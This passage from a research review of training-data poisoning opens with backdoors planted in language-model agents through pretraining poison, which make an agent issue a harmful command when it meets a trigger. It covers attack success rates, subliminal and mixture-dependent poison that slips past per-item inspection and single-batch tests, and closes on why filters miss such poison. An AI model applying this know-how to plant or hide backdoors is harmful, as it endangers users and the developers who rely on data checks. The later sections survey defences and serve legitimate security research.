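Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more demanding backdoor, one that makes an agent issue a harmful command when it meets a trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

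The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, or on about half of single attempts, when the trigger could occur in ordinary requests. It succeeded on 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string that someone has to insert. The form of the poison mattered as much as the amount. Documents that stated the rule in prose produced the 92.7% success rate, while the same share of sample dialogues produced a rate of 3.2%.

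For the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. This suggests that larger models are easier to poison, but it doesn't settle the dispute over number and percentage, because all three models trained on corpora of the same size with the same amount of poison.

Smaller doses are more directly relevant to the dispute. The table gives the success rates for the rare trigger after all training, with each row showing a single run.

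| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
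| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to this behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. It takes roughly 2,500 of them to match the amount of text in the 250 documents of the gibberish test, but 2,500 also had almost no effect.

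Neither rule explains the results for 50,000 documents. All three models received the same number, yet only the middle one was badly affected, and the model with the largest poisoned share had the lowest success rate. Chance probably accounts for much of this. At the full dose of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random seeds had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. Hu and colleagues write that success increases with model size in every configuration, but the runs with 50,000 documents are an exception.

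### What later training removes

A backdoor from pretraining matters to users only if it survives later training, and Hu and colleagues found that theirs did. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples and 92.7% after all training. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

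The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were less persistent. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. They caution that those tests used smaller models and simpler fine-tuning than developers use. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that the gibberish backdoor does survive fine-tuning, but they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

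Model size had the opposite effect in Graf and colleagues' tests. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference between companies, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because clean fine-tuning data don't contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to weaken the model's response to it, whereas any text can change a general preference. Nobody has compared the two kinds of attack in the same models.

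### Poison that no single item reveals

All the poison in these pretraining tests contained something odd that a careful reader could notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, an effect in which the training data contain nothing a reader would notice. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to share the obsession. The effect requires the student to start from the same weights as the teacher. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so it may not occur in ordinary training.

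Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data can be harmless alone but effective when mixed with clean data. They instructed a teacher model to answer in German, but it wrote only lists of numbers, in reply to prompts that contained a certain user name. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that contained the name and for none of the others.

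Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training for just as long on the poison alone had no effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers were most common, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all the lists were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, and the toy model above behaves similarly. Without clean examples, nothing distinguishes the trigger from the rest of the task, so the penalty splits the effect between w and v, and v is only 0.333. Clean examples force w towards zero and raise v to 0.5. The students seem to have learned from the contrast with clean lists that the name was what mattered.

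The effect isn't limited to data from a teacher. In another test, a model trained on 600 examples with outdated bird names rarely wrote like someone from the 19th century, even when the prompt contained the trigger name. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate of such responses to 71.9%. The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison. In a second model, the rate fell from 77.3% to 7.7% when the number of poisoned examples was cut from 600 to 100 and the total size of the training set stayed the same.

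These students also used LoRA. One model was an exception and learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. But if the effect is common, Bob can't judge a suspicious batch of data by reading its items or by training a model on that batch alone, because the danger depends on what he mixes it with.

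## Defending the training set

Mei and Zhu warn that the field of robust learning offers no protection against poisoning. Robust learning assumes that the training data are clean and prepares the model for later inputs that someone may have altered by a limited amount, as a spam filter might prepare for reworded spam. A training-set attack makes that assumption false. If Alice has already taught the filter to ignore the word "credit", a robust learner builds its safety margin around the wrong model. It also guards against further changes to data that are already false, which Mei and Zhu expect would make the model "highly obtuse".

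They suggest that Bob instead compute the optimal attack himself and inspect the items it would change, because an analyst who knows where to look may notice them. In their experiments, these items were the last year of the lake record, ordinary emails full of the word "credit", and good wines with implausibly high alcohol content.

But Bob has to guess Alice's target and her measure of effort. Against the attack that tilts the lake record, he would have to inspect the data for nearly every year. He also has to start from data that may already be poisoned. This doesn't matter when Alice alters the responses in a straight-line fit, because a point's influence depends only on its x-value. But it matters in logistic regression, where influence depends on how badly the model classifies an item, and any poison has already changed the model.

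The defences that follow don't require Bob to guess what Alice wants.

### Trimming the worst-fitting points

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed a defence called TRIM for linear regression. Suppose Bob has n honest points and Alice has added p false ones. TRIM works as follows:

1. Fit the model to n points chosen at random.
2. Keep the n points that lie closest to the fitted model.
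3. Refit the model to those points, and repeat until the error stops falling.

Say Bob is estimating an average from 0, 1 and 2, to which Alice has added 10 and 11. If TRIM starts with 0, 1 and 10, their average is 3.7. The three closest values are 0, 1 and 2, so it settles on the correct average of 1. If it starts with 2, 10 and 11, their average is 7.7. The three closest values are still 2, 10 and 11, so it stops there. TRIM always stops, but it may stop at a local optimum.

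The guarantee applies only to the best possible choice of n points. Its total squared error is no higher than that of the honest points under their own model, because Bob could have chosen exactly those points. At least n − p of the chosen points are honest, so if α = p/n, the average squared error on these honest points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the original average. With 100 honest points and 20 false ones, the factor is 1.25. The bound doesn't cover the honest points that TRIM discards.

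TRIM did better than this in tests on drug doses, loans and house prices. Its squared error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, and it took about 0.02 seconds. Without a defence, one attack on ridge regression multiplied the error on house prices by 60. Huber regression, an older method that gives outliers less weight, multiplied that error by a further 3.3. Huber regression failed because the poison resembled clean data and contained few obvious outliers. However, the attacks were designed against undefended regression, so the 1% figure may not hold against an attack designed to defeat TRIM.

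Bob also has to give TRIM an estimate of how many points are false. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that the error rises if the estimate is too low, because poisoned points stay in, or too high, because TRIM discards useful data.

### Removing outliers, with a bound on the damage

A filter can also remove suspicious points before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study two filters for classifiers. The sphere filter discards any point too far from the centre of its class. The slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres.

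Their method bounds the damage from any poison that gets past the filter. Take any fixed model. The worst that Alice can do to it is to add copies of the single allowed point on which its loss is highest. Suppose the model's average loss on the clean data is 0.05 and no allowed point has a loss above 1.5. If Alice adds one false point for every ten clean ones, the model's total loss per clean point is at most

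0.05 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.20

Bob trains the model with the lowest total loss, so his total can't be higher than this bound. With the hinge loss, every misclassified item adds at least 1 to the total, so he misclassifies at most 20% of the clean items. An algorithm searches for the fixed model that gives the lowest bound. The worst points it finds along the way form an actual attack, which shows the gap between the bound and what Alice can achieve.

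The bound is approximate and assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the training data, and that the filter removes nothing important from the clean data. The second assumption matters because, at the illustrated thresholds, each filter discarded about 30% of the clean points.

With 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. These figures are for a filter that uses the true class centres, which Bob would not know in practice. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error on the digits to 40%. For film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter used the true centres. Text has many irrelevant features, which give Alice more ways to do harm while keeping her poisoned points near the centre.

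Attackers have since designed poison specifically to get past such filters, as in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018).

### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many models any one training item can affect. Bob uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an item into a number, to sort his training data into separate parts. He trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. An item that Alice inserts or deletes affects only one part, and so at most one vote.

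Suppose 50 classifiers vote 34 to 16 on a photograph. Each inserted item can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. Eight insertions therefore cannot change the result, whatever they contain, because the winner would still lead by at least 26 to 24. Nine could produce a tie. Altering an item counts as a deletion and an insertion, so four alterations cannot change the result either.

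The certificate guarantees that the prediction won't change, but not that it was correct. It also covers backdoors in a limited sense. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee helps if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 images inserted into the training set, but for CIFAR-10 they could do so against only nine. Attacks on CIFAR-10 often alter 1% of its 50,000 training images, or 500.

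Because the vote divides the training set among the classifiers, each one trains on little data. With 20 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier would be about as weak as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' network trained on 5% of the images, which reached 75% accuracy, although the vote as a whole might do better. If Alice can only flip labels, every classifier can use all the images, but only the labels from its own part.

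It may be hard to improve much on this design. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the classifiers learn from as little data as possible, but the argument depends on an unproven conjecture.

### Adding noise to the learner

Differential privacy was invented to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. It requires a learner with some randomness, such as noise added to its weights after training or to the objective it minimizes. A learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one item, and for any set S of models,

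P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S)

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this into a limit on poisoning. Alice knows the learner but not the random noise, so she can only minimize her average risk, J. If her risk R_A is never negative, its average is

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ P(R_A > a) da

Changing one item can't reduce any of these probabilities by more than a factor of e^(−ε), so it can't reduce their integral by more than that either. Alice can change k items one at a time, and each change multiplies J by at least e^(−ε). After k changes,

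J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e^(−1) = 0.368, so at least about 37% of her original risk remains however she changes the ten items. To halve her risk, she must change at least seven. If she instead wants to increase Bob's average loss, by the same argument she can raise it by at most a factor of e^(kε), or about 2.7 for ten items.

The protection fades quickly as the attacker changes more items. With 100 changed items, the bound guarantees only 0.005% of the original risk. In one test with ε = 1, Ma and colleagues changed 100 of 1,598 wines and pushed the predicted quality of a poor wine towards a high score. The bound guarantees almost nothing there, since e^(−100) is practically zero. In other tests, the attacks fell well short of the bound, either because the bound is loose or because better attacks exist.

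The noise can also make the model much worse. On one data set of 317 items, ordinary logistic regression gave the weights (2.6, 0). The private learner with ε = 0.1 had an average half squared distance of 2.12 from those weights. That is a typical distance of about 2.1, so the noise was almost as large as the weights.

### Repairing labels with trusted items

Bob can also use machine teaching himself. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) suppose that an expert has verified a few items, too few to train a model on. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest change to the training labels that would make the learner agree with the trusted items. Bob then asks the expert to check the labels DUTI changed. An earlier paper, which Zhu lists as an application of machine teaching, repaired training data so that a model would predict certain items correctly.

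The repaired labels must also agree with the model they produce. Without this condition, DUTI could flag the wrong item. For example, Bob fits a line through the origin to the points (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The true rule is y = 2x, so the first label is false. He also has a trusted item at (4, 8). His slope is 31/14, or about 2.21. The smallest change that makes it 2 is to lower the third label from 6 to 5, because that label has the most influence. But the line would then miss the first and third points. Changing the first label from 5 to 2 is a larger repair, but it puts every point on the line.

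In practice, DUTI minimizes the sum of the loss on the trusted items, the loss on the relabelled training data, and a penalty on the total change. This is another bilevel problem, and DUTI solves it with the same implicit gradient as Mei and Zhu's attack. It starts with a penalty just small enough to allow some changes and keeps halving the penalty until it has flagged as many labels as the expert is willing to check.

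In one test, the training set consisted of 400 handwritten digits, 133 of which had labels from a network given only blurred copies. With 160 trusted digits, DUTI found the correct label for more than half of the 133 within 200 suggestions. It also did better than influence functions and a nearest-neighbour rule at finding biased decisions in loan data. In an artificial regression problem, the training data had one peak of a curve turned upside down. Three trusted points near one side of the peak were enough for DUTI to flag false points throughout it, while the other methods found only those near the trusted points.

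DUTI's ability to find consistent errors is useful against poisoned items that agree with one another. But the tests used mistakes and biases, not labels chosen by an attacker who expected the repair. The trusted items also have to cover the cases the model gets wrong. Even then, the model may disagree with them for reasons other than poisoning, such as being too simple for the data. DUTI retrains the learner at every step, and the 2018 version could handle only a few thousand training items.

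### Why sequences are harder to protect

These guarantees depend on the number of altered items, but in an autoregressive model of order d, one altered value can corrupt d + 1 rows of Bob's table. The calculation below treats each row as an item and compares ten altered rows with ten altered values that are far apart in the series, for a model of order 7 fitted to 1,000 rows.

| Guarantee | Ten altered rows | Ten altered values |
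|---|---|---|
| Trimming: limit on the error factor | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Vote: votes that Alice may change | up to 20 | up to 160 |
| Privacy with ε = 0.1: share of Alice's risk that remains | at least 37% | at least 0.03% |

Trimming is affected least in this example, but its guarantee no longer holds once half the rows are false. In a model of order 7, that can happen when Alice has altered only one value in 16.

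To use the voting defense, Bob could cut the series into separate blocks and train one forecaster on each, so that an altered value would affect only one vote. But neighbouring values are not independent, and a forecaster trained on a summer block may predict winter values poorly. The bound for outlier filters assumes that training data resemble later data, but a series can change over time.

### Learning a system while someone disturbs it

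An attacker who disturbs a real system spoils fewer rows than one who edits the record. Suppose a system halves its state at every step, and Alice adds 3 once:

8, 4, 2, 4, 2, 1

Only the step from 2 to 4 breaks the rule. The later values follow correctly from the disturbed state, so Bob can still learn the right rule from them. Least squares gives a weight of 0.56 because it averages in the false step. If Bob minimizes the sum of absolute errors instead, he gets exactly 0.5.

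Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, prove that this works for stable linear systems with several states. If the chance of an attack at each step is below 50%, minimizing absolute errors recovers the true dynamics exactly after a finite time, with high probability. Alice may choose her disturbances after seeing the whole history, and they needn't average zero. But they have to push the system in every direction on average, or the record won't vary enough to learn from.

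Some limit on Alice is necessary. If she can act at every step, she can subtract 1 whenever the state is positive and add 1 whenever it is negative. Starting from 0.5, the halving system then gives −0.75, 0.625 and −0.6875. The sign changes at every step, so any reasonable fit gives a negative weight.

Bob's task is harder if he can't see the whole state, because one hidden disturbance can affect many later observations. Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks*, allow attacks with a probability only on the order of 1/k, where k is the order of the model that Bob fits. Their estimate is exact for systems whose past has no effect after a fixed number of steps, and has a bounded error for others. *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to partly observed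 systems whose data arrive over time.

The exact result of 2024 assumes no disturbance between attacks, but real systems are always noisy. Least squares averages out ordinary noise but not biased attacks, while minimizing absolute errors can fail under persistent noise. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes*, first consider the case where Bob faces either noise or attacks but doesn't know which. They use the Huber loss, which squares errors up to a threshold μ and grows linearly beyond it. The error of Bob's estimate then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T under noise alone, where T is the length of the record, and stays below a constant multiple of μ under attacks alone. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026) presents the same kind of guarantee.

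The good theoretical result for Huber is consistent with its failure against Jagielski and colleagues' attacks. Their attacker invents whole data points, including extreme inputs. An attacker who disturbs a system can also produce an extreme state, but the next undisturbed step from it is an uncorrupted and very informative data point.

If noise and attacks occur together, no method that minimizes a single convex loss can be relied on to find the true system, even with unlimited data. Kim and Lavaei therefore have Bob work in two stages. He first minimizes absolute errors to find and remove the attacked steps, then applies least squares to the rest. His error has one term that shrinks as 1/√T and another that grows with the noise level and the number of steps he misclassifies. The method works best against large attacks, since a disturbance about the size of the noise is hard to identify.

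None of these results covers an attacker who can freely rewrite the stored record. Shinohara and colleagues' proposal to keep part of the record out of the attacker's reach suits that case better.

### Large collections of text

The certified defences scale poorly to language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Bob would need at least 501 separately trained models to certify a prediction against that many insertions by voting, even if all the models agreed. Splitting the largest corpus in that experiment among them would give each model about 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. With differential privacy, Bob would need ε = 0.004 per document to keep 37% of Alice's risk in place, which requires far more noise than the ε of 0.1 in the tests above.

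Developers instead rely on filters and rewriting, which offer no such guarantee. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments on text, these measures worked mainly against poison that looks strange. Most false claims in normal prose survived rewriting. If Bob tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone, Clarke and colleagues' poison would pass the test.
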